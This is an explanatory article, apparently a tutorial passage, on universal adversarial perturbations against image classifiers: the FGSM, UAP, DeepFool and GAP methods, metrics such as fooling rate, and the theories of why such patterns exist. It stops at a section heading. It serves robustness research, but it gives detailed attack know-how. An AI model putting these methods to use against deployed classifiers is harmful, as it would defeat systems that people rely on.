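# Universal adversarial perturbations: how UAP, GAP and RHP work, and why they are tested mostly in untargeted black-box attacks

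## Image classifiers, adversarial perturbations and kinds of attacker

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, computed to make the model answer wrongly. In image recognition, it is usually faint noise that a person barely notices but that can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Early methods computed a new perturbation for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed that one fixed pattern, a universal perturbation, can mislead a classifier on most of the images it is added to. Their method is called UAP; GAP and RHP are later ways of making such patterns. Researchers have tested patterns from all three methods on models they had no access to, but in these tests they rarely try to cause one particular wrong answer.

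### From pixels to labels

A photograph reaches a classifier as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 values, each between 0 and 255. The classifier is a function that turns this list, x, into a score for every class it knows, usually a probability. Its answer, the predicted label, is the class with the highest score. If k_c(x) stands for the score of class c, the label is

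K(x) = arg max_c k_c(x).

The classes in most of this research come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the yearly competition based on ImageNet chose 1,000 classes from 21,841 categories so that no class contains another. Each photograph has exactly one true label. Attack papers mostly report results on all or some of the 50,000 validation images from the 2012 competition.

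An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each of the image's values. All the points that receive the same label form a decision region, and two regions meet at a decision boundary, where their scores tie. A perturbation changes the label if it moves the point across a boundary. The shortest way across is perpendicular to the nearest boundary, as *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) explains. That route leads to whichever region is on the other side, but an attacker who wants a particular label must reach that label's region, which may be farther away.

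### What a budget allows

Without a limit on size the exercise would be trivial, since an attacker could paste one photograph over another. Researchers therefore set a budget, a largest permitted size for the perturbation v, and they measure size with a norm. Two norms dominate:

L2: ‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_n²)

L-infinity: ‖v‖∞ = the largest |v_i|

The L-infinity norm measures the largest change to any single value in the image. Under an L-infinity budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, every value may change by up to 10 at the same time, or about 4% of the scale. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 110 to 130. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes this budget as a popular choice for universal perturbations. Papers that rescale images to the range 0 to 1 write it as 10/255, or about 0.039.

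The L2 norm instead limits the total change, which the attacker can distribute unevenly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used an L2 limit of 2,000 alongside the L-infinity limit of 10. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 limit of 2,000 lets the attacker move every value by about 5, or move about 60 values from one end of the scale to the other and leave the rest alone. Moving every value by 10 gives an L2 norm of about 3,900, nearly double the limit. A result under one norm is therefore a poor guide to results under the other, even though each limit is about 4% of the average norm of a validation image, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put at roughly 50,000 for L2 and roughly 250 for L-infinity.

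### The gradient-sign attack

To decide how to change an image's 150,528 colour values, an attacker usually uses the loss, the number that training tries to make small. For classifiers, the loss is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true label y, so it is near zero when the model is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to increase it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL(x, y), gives the rate at which the loss would change if each colour value increased slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of these rates in one pass.

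Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the simplest attack still in use, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The attacker computes the gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. If three values have gradients of 0.02, −0.5 and 0.001 and the budget is 10, they move by +10, −10 and +10. The attacker then clips any result outside 0 to 255 to the nearest permitted value, so a value of 250 stops at 255. The sizes of the gradients can be ignored under an L-infinity budget because, to a first approximation, the loss rises by the sum of each gradient entry times its change, and that sum is largest when every value moves as far as allowed in the direction of its gradient's sign. Under an L2 budget, the best single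 step follows the gradient itself, scaled to the permitted length.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to argue that steps this small can matter. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If each of n values moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Larger images have a larger n but the same ε, so many imperceptible changes add up to a large change in the output. Noise with random signs doesn't have this effect, because its contributions to the sum cancel on average. They hypothesized that deep networks behave linearly enough to be affected in the same way, and their best-known demonstration supports this. They got GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, to label a photograph of a panda "gibbon" by moving the image's values by a single step of the 8-bit scale.

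FGSM is fast but crude. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that Kurakin and colleagues found error rates of around 63 to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32, so a sixteenfold increase in budget made little difference. This is probably because the gradient describes the loss near the original image, and one long step soon goes beyond the area where that description is accurate. Iterated versions take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

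The same attack also led to the standard defence, adversarial training, in which the model learns from both clean and perturbed images. Goodfellow and colleagues generated new FGSM images against the current model throughout training and gave clean and perturbed images equal weight in the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this reduced the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%, at a budget of a quarter of the brightness scale. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more, so the protection comes from exposure to harmful directions rather than to noise in general. As of 2021, Zhang and colleagues knew of no other defence that had survived strong white-box attacks. However, adversarially trained models can be quite inaccurate on ordinary images. In *Regional Homogeneity*, the paper that introduced RHP, Li, Bai and colleagues (2019) attacked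 an adversarially trained ImageNet model that misclassified 40.9% of their clean test images.

### What the attacker knows and what the attacker wants

To use FGSM, an attacker needs the model's parameters to compute the gradient. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the parameters of the victim model, which is the model under attack. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines white-box attacks as those made with full knowledge of the system, and says the main reason to study them is to test a system against the worst case. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks the parameters and needs another method.

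In a score-based attack, the victim model returns its scores for each query, so the attacker can try small changes and keep those that lower the score of the current label. In a decision-based attack, the model returns only labels, so the attacker learns only whether an image has crossed a decision boundary and has to trace that boundary with repeated queries. A transfer attack sends the victim no queries. The attacker uses the gradients of a surrogate model, typically one trained for the same task, to craft the perturbation, then applies it to the victim, expecting similar models to make similar mistakes.

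That expectation holds better for some pairs of models than for others. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, crafted FGSM images on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a budget of 16. ResNet-50 misclassified 49.2% of them and VGG-16, an older convolutional network, misclassified 54.6%, but a vision transformer, which is built quite differently, misclassified only 11.9%. Taking ten small steps instead of one raised the rate to 99.6% for ResNet-50 but lowered it to 36.5% for VGG-16 and 7.5% for the transformer. Success on the surrogate is therefore a poor guide to success on the victim, and changes that increase the first can reduce the second.

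Many of these tests are also "black-box" only in a loose sense. NIST has an intermediate, gray-box category for attackers who have data distributed like the victim's training data. In published transfer tests, the surrogate and victim were very often both trained on ImageNet, so much of this literature is gray-box by NIST's definition. "Black-box" is still the usual term in the literature, and here it means only that the attacker lacks the victim's parameters.

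What the attacker wants is a separate matter. An untargeted attack aims at any change of label, and on ImageNet 999 other labels will do. A targeted attack aims at one label, t, chosen in advance. FGSM covers both cases with a change of sign, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out: the targeted version steps down the loss computed for t,

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)).

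Either goal can go with either level of access:

| | Untargeted: any new label counts | Targeted: only the chosen label counts |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box:** attacker has the victim's parameters | Raise the victim's loss for the present label | Lower the victim's loss for the chosen label |
| **Black-box:** attacker lacks them | Raise the loss on a surrogate, or search by queries, until the victim errs in any way | Lower the loss for the chosen label on a surrogate, or search by queries, until the victim gives exactly that label |

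An attacker can compute a separate perturbation for each image or one for all images, and this choice is independent of both distinctions. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017), which introduced GAP, lists targeted and untargeted versions of both kinds of perturbation.

### Three ways to count success

Papers on universal perturbations use three main measures, which are not interchangeable. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added, so that K(x + v) ≠ K(x). Computing it does not require true labels. Li and colleagues use the error-rate increase, which is the error rate on perturbed images minus the error rate on clean ones, in percentage points. For targeted attacks, the natural measure is the targeted success rate, the share of perturbed images that the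 model assigns to the chosen class, which Poursaeed and colleagues call target accuracy.

As an example, a model misclassifies 25 of 100 images before any attack, and a perturbation then changes 40 of its labels, so the fooling rate is 40%. Of these changes, 30 turn a right answer wrong, 4 turn a wrong answer right, and 6 replace one wrong answer with another. The number of errors goes from 25 to 25 + 30 − 4 = 51, so the error-rate increase is 26 points. The six swaps between wrong answers raise the fooling rate but don't affect the error rate, while the four corrections raise the fooling rate and lower the error rate. The error-rate increase can never exceed the fooling rate, and it can be negative. Li and colleagues record a value of −0.1 for one attack on one defended model.

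The two measures are nearly equal for an accurate model, but the difference between them grows with clean error, which matters for defended models. If a model already misclassifies 40.9% of clean images, no attack can raise its error rate by more than 59.1 percentage points.

The same measure also goes by different names. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, define the fooling rate as the share of adversarial images with an incorrect prediction, and Wang and colleagues count their attack success rate in the same way. On the 100 images above, that gives 51%. This measure includes errors the model would make on clean images, so reporting it without the clean error rate can make an attack look much more effective than it is. When Li and colleagues used FGSM with a budget of 16 against their adversarially trained model, the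 error rate was 42.8%, only 1.9 points higher than on clean images.

Now suppose the attacker wanted the label "container ship", and the model gives that label to 12 of the 100 perturbed images. The targeted success rate is 12%. This can't be worked out from the other two measures, because the 40 changed labels could be spread over 40 classes or all be in one class that the attacker didn't choose.

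## What makes a perturbation instance-agnostic, and why such perturbations exist

### The formal definition

In the version of their paper presented at a 2017 conference, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a universal perturbation as a vector v that meets two conditions:

‖v‖_p ≤ ξ

P_{x∼μ}( K(x + v) ≠ K(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The upper line limits the size of v, measured in the ℓp norm, to the budget ξ. The lower line is the fooling condition. K(x) is the predicted label, μ is the distribution of images, x∼μ is an image drawn at random from μ after the attacker has fixed v, and P is a probability. The number δ is the largest share of images on which the attacker accepts failure. With p = ∞, ξ = 10 and δ = 0.2, the pattern may change each colour value by at most 10 and must change the label of at least 80% of images.

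Nobody can compute the probability exactly, because μ represents natural images in general, so researchers estimate it with the fooling rate on images they did not use to craft the perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues crafted their perturbations on 10,000 training images and tested them on the 50,000 validation images. Under the L-infinity budget of 10, the fooling rates on the two sets differed by less than two percentage points for each of six networks, so the perturbations generalized beyond the images used to make them.

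The definition requires the label to change on "most" images but doesn't fix a value for δ, so universality comes in degrees, and a fooling rate is more informative than the word "universal". The definition is also untargeted, because the fooling condition doesn't specify a class. A targeted version would replace K(x + v) ≠ K(x) with K(x + v) = t, where t is the label the attacker wants.

The definition involves only one classifier, K, so it doesn't require the pattern to work on other networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a pattern "doubly universal" if it works on both new images and new networks. A pattern can have either property without the other. An FGSM perturbation computed for one photograph may fool several networks on that photograph but have no effect on the next one. A pattern that fools one network on most images may rarely fool another network.

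### Fixed patterns and universal functions

The word "instance-agnostic" covers more than this definition. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, apply it to any attack that learns from a whole set of images rather than from the one under attack. What the attacker learns may be a universal perturbation or a universal function. Written out, with r(x) for an image-dependent perturbation, the possibilities are:

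- universal perturbation: x + v
- universal function: x + G(x)
- image-dependent perturbation: x + r(x)

The last two perturbations both change with x, but the attacker computes them differently. To find r(x), the attacker solves a new optimisation problem for every image, usually with many gradient computations. The attacker trains the network G only once, and then each new image needs a single pass through it.

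The generator that Yang and colleagues built is a hard case for the term. It takes an image x and a wanted class c and outputs

G(x, c) = ε · tanh(f(x, c)),

where f is the raw output of the network. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no colour value can move by more than the budget ε. During training the parameters of G change so as to lower the surrogate's loss for class c, averaged over many unlabelled images, and the surrogate itself stays fixed. The finished network is the same for every image, but the perturbation is not. By the 2017 definition it is therefore not a universal perturbation, although it is instance-agnostic in the sense that Yang and colleagues use.

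An attacker can compute a fixed pattern before seeing any image and add it without running a network, whereas a universal function G needs the image as input. Because G can learn to output the same v for every image, the best function does at least as well on the surrogate as the best fixed pattern under the same budget, and it may do much better. A high success rate for a function is therefore not evidence that a fixed pattern would do as well. GAP can produce either kind, so its results need to be separated by kind before they are compared with those of UAP.

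A generator might also receive the image and hardly use it. Suppose the budget is 10 and the outputs for any two images never differ by more than 1 in any colour value. Those small differences could still be what fools the model, since Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label of their panda with a single step of the 8-bit scale. A better test than measuring the differences is to add the output for one image, unchanged, to thousands of others. If the fooling rate stays the same, the generator has in effect learned a universal perturbation, and that fixed output satisfies the definition. If the rate collapses, the attack depends on the image, however similar the outputs look.

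### A pattern for some classes only

Another hard case keeps the pattern fixed but narrows its effect. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, crafted patterns that fool a classifier on a chosen group of classes and leave the rest alone, on the argument that a classifier which fails on everything soon raises suspicion. CD-UAP stands for class discriminative universal adversarial perturbation. Its fooling condition has two parts:

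K(x + v) ≠ K(x) for most images x from the attacked classes

K(x + v) = K(x) for most images x from the spared classes

In the paper, "targeted" classes are the classes the images belong to, not labels the attacker wants the model to output, so the attack is still untargeted in the usual sense.

To craft the pattern, Zhang and colleagues drew half of each training batch from the attacked classes and half from the spared ones, and summed two losses. For an attacked image, the loss lowers the score of its current label until another label overtakes it. For a spared image, it penalises any drop in confidence in the current label. The two aims conflict, and the result was a compromise. On ImageNet, with an L-infinity budget of 15, a pattern against three aircraft classes cut ResNet-152's accuracy on those classes from 86.0% to 7.3%, but also cut its accuracy on the other 997 classes from 78.3%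 to 62.2%.

Zhang and colleagues concede that, strictly speaking, this is no longer a universal attack, but they keep the name because the attacker still adds the same perturbation to every image. Under the formal definition, whether it counts as universal depends on μ. If μ covers all of ImageNet, a perfect CD-UAP against three classes would change the label of about 0.3% of images, far too few to meet the fooling condition. The same perturbation would meet the condition if μ covered only photographs of aircraft, and it is instance-agnostic in both cases.

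A perturbation that works across many images can barely transfer to another network. The aircraft pattern crafted on VGG-16 lowered that network's accuracy on aircraft by 69.3 points but ResNet-152's by only 0.7 points.

A control experiment by Zhang and colleagues bears on why universal perturbations exist. They crafted a pattern on images from five classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with no loss term to protect the other classes. Accuracy fell by 63.2 points on the five classes and by 53.7 points on the other 95, which were not used in the crafting. With the protective term, it fell by 48.8 and 17.3 points, respectively. Much of the universality seems to arise without being optimized for, and the attacker has to add a loss term to reduce it. This suggests that a network's weak directions are largely the same for very different images.

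### Shared directions in the decision boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for these shared directions in the geometry of the decision boundary, starting with random noise. In d dimensions, a random vector has only about 1/√d of its length along any given direction. If an image lies at distance ‖r‖₂ from the boundary, random noise therefore needs a norm of roughly √d · ‖r‖₂ to move the image across. They estimated this norm at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images.

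That figure also gives an estimate of the smallest image-dependent perturbation. CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, takes images of 227 by 227 pixels, so d ≈ 155,000 and √d ≈ 393. The distance to the boundary is therefore about 20,000/393, or 51. A universal perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000 is a tenth of the size that random noise would need, and roughly forty times the size of a perturbation computed for one image. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) measured a mean norm of 64 for near-minimal perturbations on AlexNet, a network of almost the same design, which lowers the ratio to about 31.

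If the boundary near one image had nothing to do with the boundary near another, a universal perturbation could do little better than noise. To test for a connection, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation r(x) that takes each of n validation images to the boundary. This vector meets the boundary at a right angle, so dividing it by its own length gives the boundary's unit normal, the direction in which it faces at that point. They set the normals side by side as the columns of a matrix:

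N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖₂ … r(x_n)/‖r(x_n)‖₂ ]

The singular values of N measure how varied its columns are. A singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the columns' combined length each accounts for. A matrix of 100 identical unit normals would have one singular value of 10 and 99 zeros, while 100 mutually perpendicular normals would make all the singular values 1. For CaffeNet, the singular values fall off quickly, whereas those of a matrix of random unit vectors fall off slowly. Most normals therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space.

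The next step was to see whether this subspace helps an attacker. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a random vector of L2 norm 2,000 from the span of the top 100 singular vectors and added it to images they had not used in the decomposition. The fooling rates on CaffeNet at this norm were:

| Perturbation, L2 norm 2,000 | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Random vector from the whole image space | 10% |
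| Random vector from the span of the top 100 singular vectors | nearly 38% |
| Pattern optimised with the UAP algorithm | 85% |

A rough calculation shows why the restriction to 100 dimensions matters. The boundary is about 51 away, and a random vector of length 2,000 from the whole space has a typical component of only 2,000/393, or about 5, along a given normal. If both the vector and the normal lie within the 100 dimensions, the typical component is 2,000/√100 = 200, which is more than enough to reach the boundary. However, a random vector is as likely to point away from an image's nearest boundary as towards it, so it should move about half the images the wrong way.

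Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the gap between 38% and 85% to the fact that UAP searches for the direction that fools the most images instead of picking one at random. They say the subspace of normals only partly explains why universal perturbations exist.

### Curvature

A follow-up paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), concluded that the normals could not fully account for the effect. It proved one theorem for boundaries that are flat near each image and another for boundaries that curve. Both theorems set the distance from each image to its boundary to 1.

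For the flat case, suppose that all the normals lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Then there is a vector v of norm at most

√(e·m) / δ, with e ≈ 2.718,

such that adding v or subtracting it changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the images. The full theorem also lets the normals stick out of the subspace a little, at the price of a slightly larger bound. The size grows with √m rather than √d, which is why a small m makes a classifier vulnerable.

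This result is weaker than the definition of a universal perturbation because it allows either adding or subtracting the vector, while an attacker has to commit to one sign. If a flat boundary separates two equally common classes, any vector that pushes one class toward the boundary pushes the other away from it, so it fools at most half of the images. The bound is also large. In a linear classifier with L classes, the normals span at most L − 1 dimensions, but for deep networks Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that m is typically larger than the number of classes. If m is 1,000 and δ is 0.2, the bound is about 260 times the distance to the boundary, while UAP succeeds at thirty or forty times that distance.

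Positive curvature, where the boundary bends around the image, can close the gap. Suppose an image lies inside a disk of radius R, at distance 1 from the edge, and everything outside the disk has another label. A step parallel to the nearest part of the edge leaves the disk after a distance of √(2R − 1), which is about 14 when R is 100, whereas it would never cross a straight boundary. A step in the opposite direction works equally well, so the sign of the perturbation doesn't matter.

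The curved theorem assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which, for nearly every image and most directions, the region around the image fits inside a disk of radius 1/κ. It guarantees a universal perturbation of norm at most

√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ.

The perturbation changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ − β of the images, where β is the fraction of directions in which the assumption fails. Both terms in the bound on the perturbation's size shrink as the curvature κ grows. With the illustrative values κ = 0.01, m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 31 times the distance to the boundary. The theorem assumes nothing about the normals. Its proof draws random vectors from the subspace, which also gives a way to construct an attack.

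Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried the recipe on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For 100 training images they computed the Hessian of the boundary, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how it bends. They averaged these matrices and kept the directions of greatest positive curvature. The boundary turned out to curve the same way around validation images that had played no part in this. Random vectors from the subspace, at a fifth of the norm that ordinary random noise needs, fooled nearly 85% of the validation images. That is about what UAP achieved on the same network, for which it needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from a subspace of normals could not reach such rates. (The 85% for CaffeNet above comes from a different network, dataset and budget, so the match means nothing.)

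The account would also explain why an attacker can find many universal perturbations for one network that barely resemble each other, since almost any vector from a whole subspace will do. Retraining a network on a few patterns protects it poorly because other directions in the subspace still fool it. The curved subspaces of LeNet and Network-in-Network share some directions almost exactly, which may be why patterns transfer between networks.

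The evidence is weaker for large networks. The main experiment used LeNet, and for CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues mostly showed cross-sections of the boundary. The boundary was strongly curved along a UAP pattern and almost flat along random directions, even though the UAP algorithm doesn't optimize for curvature. This is suggestive but only a correlation. A later overview, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), confirms that most of the energy of universal perturbations lies in the shared high-curvature directions. It also cautions that, for classifiers in general, a curved boundary is no easier to attack than a flat one, because the difficulty depends on the distance to the boundary. The overlap between curved and vulnerable directions is therefore an empirical finding about neural networks and doesn't follow from geometry alone.

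### Disturbing the early layers

Neither theorem explains why a network should have shared directions. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) suggests that they may come from the early layers, which every image passes through. Its attack searches for the perturbation that most disturbs the output of one hidden layer, in the hope that the disturbance will grow through the later layers. It does not use labels or decision boundaries.

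Let f_i(x) be the output of layer i. For a small perturbation v,

f_i(x + v) − f_i(x) ≈ J_i(x) v,

where J_i(x), the Jacobian, is the matrix of rates at which each output of the layer changes with each colour value. Khrulkov and Oseledets stack the Jacobians of a small batch of images and look for the vector within the budget that the stacked matrix stretches the most:

maximise Σ_j ‖J_i(x_j) v‖_q^q subject to ‖v‖_p = ξ

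The solution is a (p, q)-singular vector, which generalises the ordinary singular vector (the case p = q = 2). For an L-infinity budget, p is infinite, and they set q to 10 in most tests. They found the solution with a power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, rescaling each time, until the most strongly stretched direction dominates. One such stacked matrix for VGG-19 would take up about 30 terabytes, but they never had to form it because automatic differentiation can compute its product with a vector directly.

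With 64 images and an L-infinity budget of 10, the best patterns from Khrulkov and Oseledets's singular-vector method had fooling rates of 52% on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet-50, measured on all 50,000 validation images. With only 16 images, the rate on VGG-19 was still 56%. When Khrulkov and Oseledets ran the published UAP code with 128 images, it reached only about 20%. But their method levelled off at roughly 63% however many images they added, while UAP had reached 77.8% on the same network with 10,000 images and the same budget.

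The patterns from early layers worked best. Many looked like dense arrangements of edges, similar to published pictures of what most strongly activates the edge detectors in GoogLeNet's first layer. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that networks of all designs learn to detect edges, so edge-like noise corrupts the input to every later layer. This would explain why the same pattern works across both images and models, but it remains a conjecture, and one of their own results fits it poorly. In VGG-16, one layer had a singular value more than five times that of another but a slightly lower fooling rate, so the shape of a disturbance must matter as well as its size. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extends the method by also limiting how many values of the image the pattern may change.

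### The pattern as signal, the image as noise

A different explanation starts from the classifier's output. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), Zhang, Benz and colleagues asked whether a network given a perturbed image responds to the image or to the perturbation. They fed VGG-19 the clean image, the perturbation alone, and their sum, and recorded all 1,000 class scores for each. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the scores for the sum and the scores for each of the other two inputs. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

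They first checked the measure on ordinary photographs, adding the two images in each of 1,000 random pairs. In 445 cases the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of these it was the photograph with the higher correlation. In the other 555 cases the label matched neither photograph, and the two correlations were closer together. When one input dominates, the measure is therefore a fair guide to which one it is.

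When Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) to an image, the classifier's scores still had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the clean image. When they instead added a universal perturbation crafted to produce the label "sea lion", with an L-infinity budget of 10/255, the scores followed those of the perturbation alone, and their correlation with the clean image's scores was close to zero. Size cannot explain the difference, because the perturbation never changed a value by more than 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, while the noise had a standard deviation of about 25. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the perturbation contains features of its own and that the image behaves like noise added to it.

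Perturbations computed for a single image behaved differently. The scores for the perturbation alone were only weakly related to the scores for the perturbed image, which stayed closer to those of the clean image even though the label changed. Such a perturbation seems to form the features of a class only in combination with the image it was made for. This fits the swap test described earlier, in which an image-dependent perturbation should fail when added to another image.

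If images act only as background, it should hardly matter which ones the attacker uses to craft the pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested this by crafting targeted patterns on three other collections of photographs instead of ImageNet. The results were only slightly worse on average across eight target classes. On VGG-16, patterns crafted on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs for object detection, had a white-box targeted success rate of 74.7%. This is the best evidence for the feature account, because the account predicted the result and the attack could have failed.

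This account has limits. Plain white images and Gaussian noise made worse backgrounds than photographs did, so photographs contribute something that arbitrary noise does not. Untargeted patterns dominated less clearly than targeted ones, and Zhang and colleagues say that crafting them still requires the original training data. The correlations in the paper's main text come from one network and one randomly chosen image, with further cases in a supplement.

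Yang and colleagues later found something similar when they stretched their generator's perturbations to the full brightness range and gave them to a classifier without an image. The classifier confidently predicted the target class. A perturbation from an iterative image-dependent attack, treated the same way, behaved like noise. A universal function can apparently learn a strong class pattern of its own even when it can adapt to each image.

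### Whether the explanations conflict

Jetley and colleagues supply a link between the geometry and the features. They repeated the curvature analysis for each class separately, using the boundary between that class and all the others. Moving an image along the most positively curved direction for a class raised the score of that class until it overtook the rest, almost regardless of the image they started from. On CIFAR-10, a mild diamond-shaped striping turned a deer into a "frog". They found that the score of class c splits approximately into two parts,

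k_c(x) ≈ G_c(s) + H_c(x⊥),

where s is the amount of the direction present in the image and x⊥ is everything else in it. The curve that links s to the score therefore has nearly the same shape for every image. In geometric terms, this is a shared direction of high curvature. In the terms Zhang and colleagues use, it is a feature that the network recognises whatever the background.

The networks also use these same directions to classify ordinary images. When Jetley and colleagues kept only the components of an image along a fairly small number of highly curved directions, many classifications stayed the same, while the flat directions contributed almost nothing. They argue that a defence which suppresses the vulnerable directions must therefore also reduce accuracy. On this view, universal perturbations are a by-product of how the networks classify, so a designer could not fix them in isolation.

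The two accounts mostly explain different things. The geometry explains how a single pattern can work at a tenth of the norm of random noise, why a few dozen images can be enough to find one, and why there are so many of them, but not what the patterns contain. The feature account explains their class-like content and why untargeted patterns tend to push very different images into the same few labels. But a correlation between scores only describes the pattern's dominance, without explaining why such a faint signal outweighs a whole photograph.

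The explanations disagree about whether curvature is a cause. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call it the governing factor, while Zhang and colleagues say that their explanation does not rely on it. A linear classifier shows that a perturbation can dominate an image without curvature. Its boundaries are all flat and, ignoring constant terms, its scores add, k(x + v) = k(x) + k(v), so the perturbation determines the predicted class whenever its score differences are larger than the image's. Jetley and colleagues also found that the directions of high curvature are largely those along which the class scores change fastest, and that they could recover equivalent directions from ordinary image-dependent perturbations without computing curvature. Curvature may therefore be a marker of the features a network relies on most, rather than the reason they can be exploited. One could test this by flattening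 a network's boundaries while leaving its features intact, then checking whether universal perturbations of the same size still work.

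## UAP: building one perturbation image by image

The fooling rate of a universal perturbation is hard to optimise directly because it counts changed labels. A tiny change to the perturbation usually leaves the count the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. UAP, the algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published along with their definition of universal perturbations, avoids this problem by handling one image at a time. For a single image, an attacker can compute a small step that changes the label, and UAP adds these steps together into one perturbation.

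The attacker needs the model's parameters, a set X of m images, a budget ξ and the share δ of images on which failure is acceptable. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x_i. If K(x_i + v) ≠ K(x_i), the pattern already fools the model on this image, so skip it.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra step that changes the label: Δv_i = arg min_r ‖r‖₂ subject to K(x_i + v + r) ≠ K(x_i).
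4. Add the step and project the result back into the budget: v ← P(v + Δv_i).
5. After the last image, compute the fooling rate on X. Stop if it is above 1 − δ. If not, keep v and go through the images again.

In step 3, the search starts at x_i + v rather than x_i, so the new step adds only the change still needed to fool the model on that image. The algorithm accepts any universal perturbation within the budget that fools enough images, so it does not search for the smallest one.

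### DeepFool's linear step

For step 3, UAP uses an earlier attack on single images, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built around the case of a linear classifier. With two classes, such a classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b and assigns the label by the sign of f. The boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0, and the shortest way to it runs along w:

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂².

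Take w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the point x = (3, 4). Then f(x) = 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and ‖w‖₂² = 25, so r = −0.8 · (3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2). This step has length 4 and ends at (0.6, 0.8), where f is zero.

With many classes there is one boundary between the current label c and each other class j. For each j, DeepFool computes the gap between the two scores and the direction in which that gap closes fastest:

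gap_j = k_c(x) − k_j(x)

w_j = ∇k_j(x) − ∇k_c(x)

The distance to boundary j is gap_j / ‖w_j‖₂. DeepFool picks the class with the smallest distance and steps by gap_j · w_j / ‖w_j‖₂². This class is often not the one with the second-highest score. Suppose c leads one class by 20 points, with ‖w_j‖₂ = 5, and another by 12 points, with ‖w_j‖₂ = 2. The boundaries are 4 and 6 away, so DeepFool steps toward the first class even though the second has a higher score.

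A neural network isn't linear, so the formula gives only an approximate step. DeepFool takes that step, recomputes the scores and gradients at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. The result tends to land on the boundary, so in their experiments Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard lengthened the total perturbation by 2% to push the image across. They describe the procedure as greedy and not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, although in practice it finds very small ones. On CaffeNet, the average DeepFool perturbation had an L2 norm of 0.27% of the image's norm. For FGSM, the figure was 3.5%, with the perturbation size set just large enough to fool the network on 90% of images.

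DeepFool also has an L-infinity version with the step gap_j / ‖w_j‖₁ · sign(w_j), where ‖w_j‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in w_j. This is an FGSM step with its size calculated from the gap. But UAP as published minimises the L2 norm of the extra step even when the budget is L-infinity. An L2 step can change a few colour values a lot, and the projection then reduces some of those changes.

DeepFool always moves toward the nearest decision boundary, so it works only in the untargeted case, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes. UAP is built from DeepFool steps, so it is untargeted too.

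### Projection back into the budget

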